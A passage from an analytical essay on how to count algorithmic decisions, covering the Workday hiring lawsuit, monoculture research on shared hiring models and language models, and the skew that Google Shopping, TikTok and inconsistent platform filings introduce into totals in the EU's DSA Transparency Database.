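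Workday now argues that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent. Workday's preferred unit is therefore a single job, which is much smaller than a deployment. The court's order and Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's November 2026 filings together give at least five ways of counting the same software.

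| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Unified policy, as alleged | 1 |
| Companies that built the challenged features | 2 |
| Challenged features | 3 |
| Employers in the plaintiffs' declarations that enabled a feature | 112 |
| Job openings covered by the proposed classes | Thousands |

The 112 employers are only those the plaintiffs happened to mention, so the full number of deployments is probably larger. Employers can also enable more than one feature.

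### A billion rejections and an unknown number of people

The number of applications is also a limited measure of algorithmic involvement. Workday's figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications includes those to employers that had not enabled any AI feature. Dayton's BIN 1340 relays a Reuters report of the plaintiffs' claim, citing a Workday witness, that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 13 applications for each offer.

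Nobody has published the number of those applications that an AI feature scored. Of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112, or about 18%, had enabled such a feature. Applying that share to 356 million would give about 65 million applications a year. This estimate is poor because the declarations are not a random sample, and the employers that enabled the features may receive far more or far fewer applications than the rest.

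The number of people is even less certain. In 2025, Workday put the number of potential plaintiffs at "hundreds of millions". In November 2026, when it opposed a request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability, it referred to "millions of applicants". The two groups are defined differently, but the range is still very wide for one company in one lawsuit. Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who have joined the age claim so far.

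The court tried to find these people through a list of deployments. Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled its AI features, and an administrator could then compare a person's applications with the employers on that list. Neither the model's name nor the figure of a billion rejections would have been enough to find them. Lin also allowed Workday to leave out a customer that had enabled HiredScore's features if Workday could "determine definitively" that the customer had received no scores or rankings from them. This brings the list closer to a record of actual use than a list of subscriptions would be.

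The public may never learn from the dispute whether the software treats older applicants differently. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. In June 2026 the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of rulings in the case.

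Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had enabled a feature and employers that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. With about 13 applications for every offer, most applications fail, so both groups would produce many rejections even if the features had made rejection more likely for some applicants. A useful comparison would measure how often similar older and younger applicants advanced in each group.

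The judge has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027 on whether to allow the class actions and whether to break up the group bringing the age claim. If she breaks it up, each person would have to pursue that claim individually, so one case about the same software could become thousands.

### The effective number

A concentration measure can reduce the distortion of giving every model equal weight. Suppose one vendor's model takes part in 60% of a country's algorithmically involved hiring decisions and another vendor's in 30%. Ten large employers have each built their own tool, and each tool takes part in 1%. A register would list 12 models, even though two of them take part in 90% of the decisions.

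The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

The squares of 0.60 and 0.30 are 0.36 and 0.09. The square of 0.01 is 0.0001, so the ten in-house tools together add 0.001. The sum is 0.451, and one divided by 0.451 is about 2.2. The country has 12 models, but its decisions are about as concentrated as if 2.2 models handled equal shares of them.

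The sum means there is a 45.1% chance that two of the country's decisions, picked at random, involved the same model. If *n* models had equal shares, that chance would be one in *n*, so the effective number is the *n* that gives the same chance. It would be 12 if all the models had equal shares, and 1 if a single model handled every decision. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration and call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

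The measure reduces the influence of small tools, but someone still has to decide what counts as one model before calculating the shares. Suppose the larger vendor has 200 customers of equal size and the smaller one has 100. The table shows the results for the same decisions under different rules.

| How the decisions are grouped | Count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| By model, as above | 12 | 2.2 |
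| By model, but the larger vendor's product turns out to be two models, with 40% and 20% | 13 | 3.4 |
| By foundation model, if both vendors build on the same one | 11 | 1.2 |
| By deployment | 310 | 270 |

Grouping by deployment raises the effective number from 2.2 to 270, so someone who counts each employer's use as a separate system could use the same formula to argue that hiring is highly varied. The model is the right unit for a question about common control. The figure of 270 instead measures how widely responsibility for using the software is spread.

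The second row resembles Workday's position. Outsiders who treated its three challenged features as one model would overstate concentration. To avoid this, they would need to know which feature scored which applications, and perhaps only Workday and its customers could tell them.

The third row involves a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt for their own products. Two vendors might sell rival hiring tools that use the same foundation model to assess applicants' CVs. An effective number calculated from the vendors' names would be 2.2, even though a flaw in the shared model could affect 90% of decisions. Counting the two products as one lowers it to 1.2. That is probably too low, since each vendor may add its own training data and instructions, and the two tools may often disagree about the same applicant. The two figures are best treated as a range, and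 narrowing it would require vendors to disclose which models they build on.

Products that share no components can still behave alike. Two vendors that independently train models on similar hiring records may favour the same applicants, but the effective number would not reflect this similarity. Whether such similarity, or sharing one model, harms applicants is a separate question.

Missing data can also distort the effective number, and less predictably than it distorts a simple count. If a register omitted all ten in-house tools, its count would fall from 12 to 2, but the effective number would fall only from 2.2 to 1.8. This is an advantage when small tools are the most likely to go unreported. But if the register omitted only the largest vendor, the effective number would also be about 1.8, although 60% of the decisions would be missing. The effective number alone therefore doesn't show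 whether a register is missing a small share of decisions or most of them.

The calculation also requires each model's share of decisions, which most registers don't include. The hospital survey likewise records the kinds of supplier a hospital uses but not how many patients each model scores. Vendors could provide some of these figures, but not for tools that employers build themselves.

A national figure can also miss local monopolies. Suppose a country has ten regions of equal size, and each region has a different vendor's model screening every job application. The national effective number would be 10, but an applicant who could work only near home would be screened by the same model at every employer.

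## Whether repeated decisions by one model should count separately

Suppose 1,024 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by the other nine.

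| | Ten independent judgements | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Decisions | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Rejections | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| People whom all ten employers reject | 1 | 512 |

Both job markets have the same total numbers of people, decisions and rejections, although half the applicants in one market are rejected everywhere. The effective number of models would distinguish the markets (10 against 1), but it would not detect the same pattern if ten unrelated models happened to reject the same 512 people.

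When ten employers use the same model and all reject an applicant, the rejections could be counted as one decision, because nine of them add no new judgement. They could also be counted as ten, because each employer had its own vacancy and could have overruled the score, and the applicant missed out on a different job each time. Ten is the right count for an appeals office, but it is misleading as a measure of how many chances the applicant had.

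### A measure of repeated rejection

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models with shared components. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure whether this leads to the same people losing out everywhere. If *r*₁ is the first institution's rejection rate, *r*₂ the second's and so on, their homogenization measure is

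*H* = (share of people whom every institution rejects) / (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ)

The denominator is the share of people every employer would reject if the decisions were independent. In the example, *H* is 1 if the employers judge independently and 512 if they share a score. A value above 1 means that more people are rejected everywhere than chance would predict, and 0 means that everyone is accepted somewhere. Dividing by the expected share keeps strict institutions from looking homogeneous just because they reject many people.

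*H* is hard to compare between settings because its maximum depends on the number of institutions and how strict they are. If ten employers share a model that rejects 90% of applicants, *H* is only 2.6, because ten independent decisions at the same rate would still leave 35% of applicants rejected everywhere. Reports of *H* should therefore include the share of people rejected everywhere.

In early work, Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on the same data reliably raised *H* on three datasets that fairness researchers often use, but building on the same foundation model did not always raise it. Much depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. Training a simple classifier on top of it consistently gave more homogeneous results than retraining it. A list of which products share components is therefore only a rough guide to which ones reject the same people.

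### Two employers and one ranking

A shared model can also make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proved that this can happen even when the model is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. In the paper's setup, two employers hire one person each. Each employer either ranks the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other's, or uses an algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking. They then choose in random order, each hiring the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

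A made-up example has three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. An employer's own ranking puts the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 70% of the time. When either ranking is wrong, the excellent candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

If both employers make their own rankings, the one that goes first hires the excellent candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other employer ranks the two remaining candidates itself and picks the excellent one 70% of the time, which is higher than 60% because one of the ordinary candidates has gone. Together they hire the excellent candidate 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time.

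If both employers use the algorithm, the one that goes second takes the next name on the same list. Together they hire the excellent candidate only 85% of the time, because the algorithm ranks that person last the other 15%. Yet the table of each employer's own chance of hiring the excellent candidate shows that neither has a reason to give up the algorithm.

| | Other employer uses its own ranking | Other employer uses the algorithm |
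|---|---|---|
| Uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
| Uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, each ends up with 42.5% instead of 44%. The best combination, with one employer using the algorithm and the other its own judgement, finds the excellent candidate 91% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, an employer that hires second must do better when the employer that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. The trap disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the made-up case, two employers sharing an algorithm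 with 80% accuracy would find the excellent candidate 90% of the time.

The loss is probably modest in most markets of this kind. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse off a hiring market can be when employers choose their sources of advice selfishly, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. But the mechanism still matters for what to count, because two employers that share a ranking make two decisions based on a single evaluation of the candidates.

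### Three million applicants

Evidence from real employers is scarce because it requires following the same people from one employer to another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) does this with records from the vendor pymetrics, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random players, and the model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The study treats applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to read those the model hadn't recommended.

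Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models turned down about 42% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, about 3% of these people would have got no recommendation, or about 6% if these people tended to apply for positions where the models turned down half of applications. By this rough calculation, *H* was between 1.6 and 3.3.

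Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, when independence would predict at most 0.1%. That ratio is much larger than the ratio for four applications, but it is based on only about 21 people, while the figure for four applications is based on about 3,600. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

Part of the explanation is that the vendor kept each person's game results and used them again for any application in the next 330 days, so a bad result in March could still affect applications the following winter. The same model also assessed some applicants twice. Forty-two models served more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Repeats within a company were probably more common, since the 1,746 positions used only 555 models.

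To see what would happen if people applied more widely, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. The researchers then simulated people applying to a random selection of the models that someone like them might plausibly encounter. It took 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. On this test, 25 decisions by one vendor's models protected an applicant from being rejected everywhere about as well as 10 independent decisions, even though each came from a different model. Counting decisions as one only when they came from the same model would therefore miss much of the repetition.

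Merging all of a vendor's decisions would go too far, because it can hide discrimination. US regulators look for cases in which a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio well above four-fifths. When the researchers tested each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants fell below four-fifths in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

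### Language models that agree

Employers that buy from different vendors may still get similar decisions if the products rely on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more than others. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that competition to build better models may not bring more variety.

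Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 75% if all the employers had used one model and 0.3% if they had judged independently. Using a variety of models greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected everywhere, but the decisions were still far from independent. However, the employers were all filling the same job, so some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for it.

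More recent work suggests that the agreement arises largely in post-training, the later stage of development that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten openly available models from different developers, each before and after post-training. The models repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a vacancy. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. If the candidate each model picked more often had been random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

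Most of the increase came from models agreeing about skills and experience, because post-training made them better at matching candidates to vacancies. Some of it was less benign, with the post-trained models excluding 20.1% of candidates aged 45 or over and 14.5% of otherwise identical candidates aged 35 or under.

The 17.3% figure is better evidence that the models agree than an estimate of how many people would find no work. All ten models compared the same pair of candidates, so an excluded candidate lost to the same rival nine or ten times. Someone who applied to ten real employers would face different competitors at each.

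### Agreement without sharing

All these comparisons use independence as the baseline, but employers' decisions can also be correlated because some applicants are stronger than others. In a third version of the job market, the ten employers share no software and never consult each other, but half the applicants are strong and half are weak. Each employer rejects 20% of the strong applicants and 80% of the weak ones, so it still rejects half overall. All ten employers reject 55 of the 1,024 people, almost all of them weak, so *H* is 55 even though there is no monoculture.

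One of the main arguments in the pymetrics study is weak because it relies on a comparison with applicants who varied less than real ones do. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Rejection by everyone was about as common as it would be if the firms decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues took this as a sign that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of having one vendor assess everybody. But the economists had designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants vary, and ten human recruiters would also tend to turn down the same weak ones. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so it's hard to know how much of the excess is due to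 the vendor.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same problem in research on language models. They reanalysed two large sets of multiple-choice answers, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models the excess became slightly negative.

Their correction can also hide real monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models no longer seemed to agree too much, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. The excess agreement returned when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so someone has to decide which kinds of agreement are acceptable. Few people would mind if every hospital rejected surgeons without a medical degree, but many would object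 if every employer rejected someone because of the same poor performance at computer games one afternoon.

A correlation can be close to meaningless without a baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

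### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture shuts more people out, mainly because employers have a limited number of jobs. If each of the ten employers in the opening example has one vacancy, ten people get jobs and 1,014 don't, whether or not the employers share a model. With a shared ranking, one employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. Using different models would reduce the number left out only if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, and then only because there would be more jobs.

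One reply is that getting past the software matters in itself. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both the 2022 and the 2026 studies of repeated rejection, argues that an applicant has a real chance only if a human considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing the screening does little for someone who doesn't then get the job.

They also reject the idea that varied models protect people from being shut out as a group. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs and each employer uses a different model, a candidate can miss out without being ranked in the bottom ten by all 90. Even a candidate whom every model ranks second will get no job if each employer hires a different favourite.

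Variety in rankings also doesn't ensure that different people miss out each year. Suppose two employers each hire one person. One ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Cal, and the other ranks them Cal, Ben, Ana, so they hire Ana and Cal. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, they hire the same two people and Ben is jobless again. If they had shared a ranking, reversing it would have changed who missed out.

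Kim and colleagues found some support for this more relaxed view when they simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 single-job employers. With one shared model, the applicants who got jobs got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, versus about seven times as likely when employers' preferences were random.

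The arguments for variety that Hedden and Raghavan accept are about information. Several independent models together provide more information about the candidates than one equally good model does. Hedden and Raghavan find a related argument about exploration perhaps the most compelling. If a shared model underrates a good candidate, nobody hires that person or discovers the mistake, whereas with separate models somebody is more likely to hire them. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate models did better than one shared model of the same quality, but a shared model that pooled all the separate models' initial information did better still. Hedden and Raghavan concede that pooling may not be practical, since asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

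The argument from fixed places is convincing for jobs, so the opening example doesn't show that a shared model made 512 people unemployed. But the argument doesn't work for decisions with no fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor. Many decisions by governments and platforms are like this. Ten agencies that share a fraud score can all suspend the same claimant, and nobody else gets paid as a result. In such cases a shared model can increase the number of people refused everywhere.

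### What to publish alongside the count

Repeated decisions by one model should still count separately in the total, because each can require its own appeal or repayment. But the total should be accompanied by a second figure, most usefully the distribution of outcomes per person. For example, a table could cover everyone who received four decisions in a year and show how many people had no refusals, one refusal, and so on up to four. Derek Mobley would appear once in a table of this kind, among people with more than a hundred applications and no job. Separate tables for people with similar qualifications would help to show whether refusals reflect a shared model or a weak application.

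A vendor like pymetrics can produce this table because it gives each applicant one identification number. Where nobody can match people's records, the next best figure is the correlation between institutions' decisions. An auditor can estimate it by running the same thousand test cases through each institution's model, without learning who applied where. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that *m* correlated ones are worth, which works for decisions too:

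*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two institutions' decisions. Ten decisions count as ten if the correlation is 0 and as one if it is 1. In the job market with strong and weak applicants, the correlation is 0.36, so ten decisions count as about 2.4, which is between the two disputed answers of ten and one.

The correlation can't replace the distribution, however. Suppose a shared score gives 36% of applicants the same verdict from all ten employers, while the employers judge everyone else independently, and each employer still rejects half. The correlation is still 0.36, but the number of people rejected by all ten employers rises from 55 to 185.

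Both figures also need context about what is at stake. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) judge how severely an algorithm limits people's opportunities by its pervasiveness and its strictness. Pervasiveness is the range of people and opportunities it affects, and strictness is whether a bad score is an absolute bar or only a mild disadvantage. Ten matching rejections are a nuisance in a city with a thousand employers, but they may force someone to move from a town with only ten.

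## How high-volume screening dominates a count of decisions

When every decision counts separately, the biggest source of decisions largely determines the total. In the invented country, one content filter made 99% of the decisions, so the employers and agencies could have changed how they worked without much effect on the national figures. A real example is the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services.

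In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 platforms, which had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. At that rate, platforms file about as many statements in a week as there were decisions by the 13 Swedish agencies in all of 2019.

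Adding those agencies' 148 million decisions to a year of statements would give about 7.9 billion decisions, 43.7% of them fully automated. If the agencies went back to deciding every tax return, benefit claim and permit by hand, the share would fall only to 42.2%. The European Commission put the database's own share at 42% on 23 August, and about two weeks later it was a point higher.

### What platforms have to file

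The DSA requires every hosting service, including web and cloud hosts, to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their content for being illegal or against its terms. Only online platforms, which also spread content to the public, must send copies to the database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These platforms include social networks, app stores and marketplaces. The largest platforms began filing in September 2023, and the rest had to start in February 2024.

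Restrictions range from labelling a post to closing an account or stopping someone's payments. The European Commission's *Research API*, a guide for researchers who query the database, includes a sample record in which Amazon disabled access to a product in Germany because the listings did not meet German law on electrical equipment. Disabling access to a product and closing an account each add one statement to the total.

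The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out two fields in which platforms describe automation. One records whether software detected the content, and the other records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. If software detects a possible counterfeit and an employee then removes it, the platform would presumably report automated detection and a decision that was not automated. An algorithm was still involved in the sense used here, so the headline 43% understates algorithmic involvement in the decisions on file.

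Platforms don't file statements about content they check and leave alone. The 43% is therefore a share of restrictions, and it can't show how much of what people post or sell goes through a filter. The statements also contain no personal data, so researchers can't use them to count the people affected.

Not all of these problems are the database's fault, because measuring automation across society was never one of its legal purposes. Those are transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Big data, small answers* that the database falls short even of these.

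### One shopping service

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, when only the largest platforms had to file. Google Shopping submitted 52.2% of them, TikTok 17.1%, Amazon 10.8% and Facebook 9.8%. The paper gives shares for 15 platforms, but the effective number of sources works out at only about 3.1.

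Google Shopping apparently still accounts for "the large majority" of statements, according to Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, which describes rebuilding the data with the Commission's own software. Almost all of these statements record the removal of product listings as outside the scope of the service. Two of the three violations that platforms report most often, unsafe or prohibited products and consumer information infringements, also relate more to shopping than to the expression of opinions.

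We can use the 2023 data to estimate roughly how much Google Shopping affects the automated share. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping, TikTok, AliExpress and Google Maps fully automated most or all of their decisions. If we treat those four as fully automated and every other platform as not automated at all, 72% of the statements were automated. Without Google Shopping, the figure falls to 42%.

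Nobody appears to have published an equivalent figure for 2026, and the headline 43% is compatible with almost any answer.

| Google Shopping's share of statements | Other platforms' automated share, if Google Shopping automates everything | Other platforms' automated share, if Google Shopping automates nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 61% |
| 40% | 5% | 72% |
| 52% | Impossible | 90% |

If one service filed 52% of the statements and marked them all as fully automated, the overall fully automated share would be at least 52%, not 43%. So if Google Shopping still files a large majority of the statements, it can no longer be marking nearly all of its decisions as fully automated.

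The closest available substitute covers only social media, leaving out Amazon, AliExpress and the other marketplaces. Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its 169 million statements as fully automated, which is 24% of the eight platforms' total. The fully automated share for social media was therefore at least 24%. It was at most about 33%, a figure that includes every statement the other platforms could have marked the same way.

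The total number of statements is also unstable. On 14 June 2026, the European Commission showed 2.2 billion for the previous six months, so the total rose by 70% in less than three months. It may once have been far higher, because an undated example in the Commission's guide for researchers returns a count of 9.6 billion from an index that holds only six months of statements. The recent rise probably came from a few large marketplaces delisting more products or changing how they filed, since algorithmic involvement in European life is unlikely to have grown that much over one summer.

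### The composition effect

A pooled percentage can poorly describe most of the institutions in the pool. In a made-up example, one platform files 90 million decisions, 20% of them automated, and nine others file 1 million each, 90% of them automated.

| | Decisions | Automated decisions | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform | 90 million | 18 million | 20% |
| Nine small platforms together | 9 million | 8.1 million | 90% |
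| All ten | 99 million | 26.1 million | 26% |

Nine of the ten platforms automate 90% of their decisions and the other automates 20%, so the average of their shares is 83%. The pooled share, which is the chance that a decision picked at random was automated, is 26%. An appeals body planning its workload needs the pooled share, while a regulator who wants to know how platforms usually work needs the average or, better, all ten shares.

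Neither figure gives the share of people who received an automated decision. If the large platform's 90 million decisions all concerned the products of 5,000 merchants, and the small platforms' decisions concerned millions of different users, that share could be close to 90%.

In the Swedish audit, the pooled share was higher than the average, because the large processes were more automated than the small ones.

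Pooling can also reverse the apparent direction of a trend, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that a year later the large platform has tripled its filings to 270 million and automates 22% of them, up from 20%, while the small platforms automate 95%, up from 90%. Every platform has become more automated, but the pooled share has fallen from 26% to 24% because the least automated platform now makes up more of the total.

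Drolsbach and Pröllochs ran into this problem when they pooled several platforms' early statements from the database in one statistical model of automated moderation. TikTok had filed more than 60% of those statements, so its practices heavily influenced the result, as Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci pointed out in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2025).

By the second half of 2025, TikTok's share of the eight platforms' statements had fallen to 27%. If TikTok fully automated 91% of its decisions in both periods and the other seven platforms fully automated none, the pooled share of fully automated decisions would have dropped from at least 55% to 24% without any platform changing how it made decisions. The real drop was probably different, since some of the other platforms report full automation, but a newspaper could easily have misreported it as a return to human moderators.

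### How filing rules create the count

The large platforms must also publish transparency reports twice a year, with totals for the same moderation work. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for the second half of 2025. The table covers restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which make up most of the statements.

| | Statements in the database, millions | Actions in the platforms' reports, millions |
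|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |
| Total | 624.70 | 793.63 |

The reports contain 27% more actions than the database. TikTok accounts for about half the difference. Some of that may come from late filing, since half of TikTok's statements arrived more than 17 days after the decision. Late filing can't explain the gap for LinkedIn, which filed its statements almost immediately but had 27 times as many actions in its reports as in the database. The database count is sometimes higher. For actions that followed a notice about illegal content, Snapchat had 1.8 million statements in the database and 2,961 actions in its reports.

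These differences can greatly change a comparison between platforms. Pinterest filed about two statements per user, so in the database it took more than 700 times as many own-initiative actions per user as LinkedIn. In the platforms' own reports, the ratio is about 30. Pinterest may well moderate more heavily than LinkedIn, but most of the 700-fold difference seems to come from what each company chose to file.

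X is missing statements because it has filed them only about illegal content since the database opened, although the DSA also covers breaches of a platform's terms. Almost all of its roughly 220,000 statements for the half-year concern synthetic media. X marked nearly all of them as involving no automation, even though it made the decisions on the day users posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible.

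Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million statements and marked none as fully automated, yet Meta, which owns both, reported extensive automated moderation in its transparency reports. If Meta had marked them all as fully automated, the fully automated share across the eight platforms would have been 38 percentage points higher. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. Treating both companies' statements as fully automated would give a share of at least 89%, compared with 24% to 33% under the labels they used. The true share is probably between these figures, but its exact value depends on what "fully" means. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions because platforms interpret the term differently.

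The count depends partly on the design of the form. A platform that blocks a video throughout the EU files one statement that lists the countries. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, found that platforms had applied 99% of the decisions in 439 million statements uniformly across the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area. If the rule had been one statement per country, there would have been at least 11.7 billion statements for the same restricted content, and the share of automated decisions would have hardly changed.

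The form requires each statement to have an identifier that is unique within the platform, so the database rejects a statement sent twice under the same identifier. This prevents one kind of inflation, but it doesn't determine what belongs in one statement. If a merchant sells a shirt in five sizes and eight colours, a marketplace that lists every combination separately could delist it with 40 decisions, while a marketplace with a single page for the shirt would need one.

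The European Commission discussed the inconsistencies with the largest platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, and the participants said they were willing to help publish the most accurate data possible, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Better filing would make the totals more reliable, but Google Shopping would still dominate them.

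### Ways to limit one source's weight

The easiest remedy is to report separate totals. The Commission's guide for researchers already includes sample queries that count decisions by platform, type of content and level of automation. Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* similarly advises users to pick a platform before aggregating. Separate totals keep all the data, and nobody has to decide in advance which decisions matter. In the 2023 sample, for example, platforms gave illegality as the reason for only 0.2% of decisions, or about 260,000 in ten days. These decisions deserve their own total because they are hard to notice in a total of 131 million.

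However, separate totals depend on how informative the labels are. Pinterest entered "other" as the content type for every statement, and Meta did so for more than three-quarters of its statements, all of which concerned accounts. In July 2025 the Commission merged the category for content outside a platform's scope into "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Google Shopping's delistings fit most naturally in the old category, so they are now grouped with unrelated breaches. Totals by type of restriction also overlap, because one decision can both remove a post and suspend the account behind it.

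Another option is to count only decisions above a threshold of importance. The GDPR's test, whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, would probably keep most account closures and exclude most delistings. The decisions left in the database would be more like those about loans, benefits and jobs that people usually have in mind when they worry about algorithmic decisions.

But the importance of a decision depends on whom it affects. Losing one listing could cost a potter who sells a single teapot design most of a month's income, while a department store may not notice. The statements in the database include neither the seller's income nor the content itself, so nobody could use them to apply the threshold reliably. Small decisions also add up. A merchant who loses 10,000 listings in a day may be worse off than someone with a suspended account, though none of the 10,000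 decisions would meet the threshold alone. Applying the threshold to all of a platform's decisions about one user in a month would solve this, but only the platform could do it. Platforms would also have a reason to classify decisions as unimportant, and US agencies' use of the "high-impact" label has already shown how easily such a category can shrink.

Averaging across institutions removes the effect of volume entirely, which goes too far for most purposes. In Maynard's figures, the 60 largest filers account for about 99.97% of all statements. If the same share held for the 3.8 billion statements, the other 307 platforms filed about 1.1 million, yet they would have 84% of the weight in an average of all 367. The average would mostly describe small websites that few people use. It would also depend on what counts as an institution, since Facebook and Instagram share moderators and guidelines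 but would count as two.

A cap limits the share of the total that any one source can have by scaling down the weight of its decisions. In the example of ten platforms, the result depends heavily on where the cap is set.

| Largest share allowed for any platform | Automated share |
|---|---|
| No cap | 26% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 25% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 83% |

With ten platforms, capping each platform's weight at 10% gives them all equal weight, so the result is the average across platforms. A researcher can get any answer between the pooled share and this average by choosing the cap, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one level to another. A capped figure also doesn't describe any real group of decisions. The cap might be acceptable in an index that tracks change over many years, if researchers set it before seeing the results.

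The best default is to publish a separate total for each type of decision, with and without its largest source. In the example, the figures would be 26% with the large platform and 90% without it, so readers would see that one platform caused the difference. This takes one extra calculation and no judgement about importance. A threshold is still useful for a second figure, especially for people drafting rights to an explanation or appeal, who need to know how many serious decisions those rights would cover.

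### When trivial decisions add up

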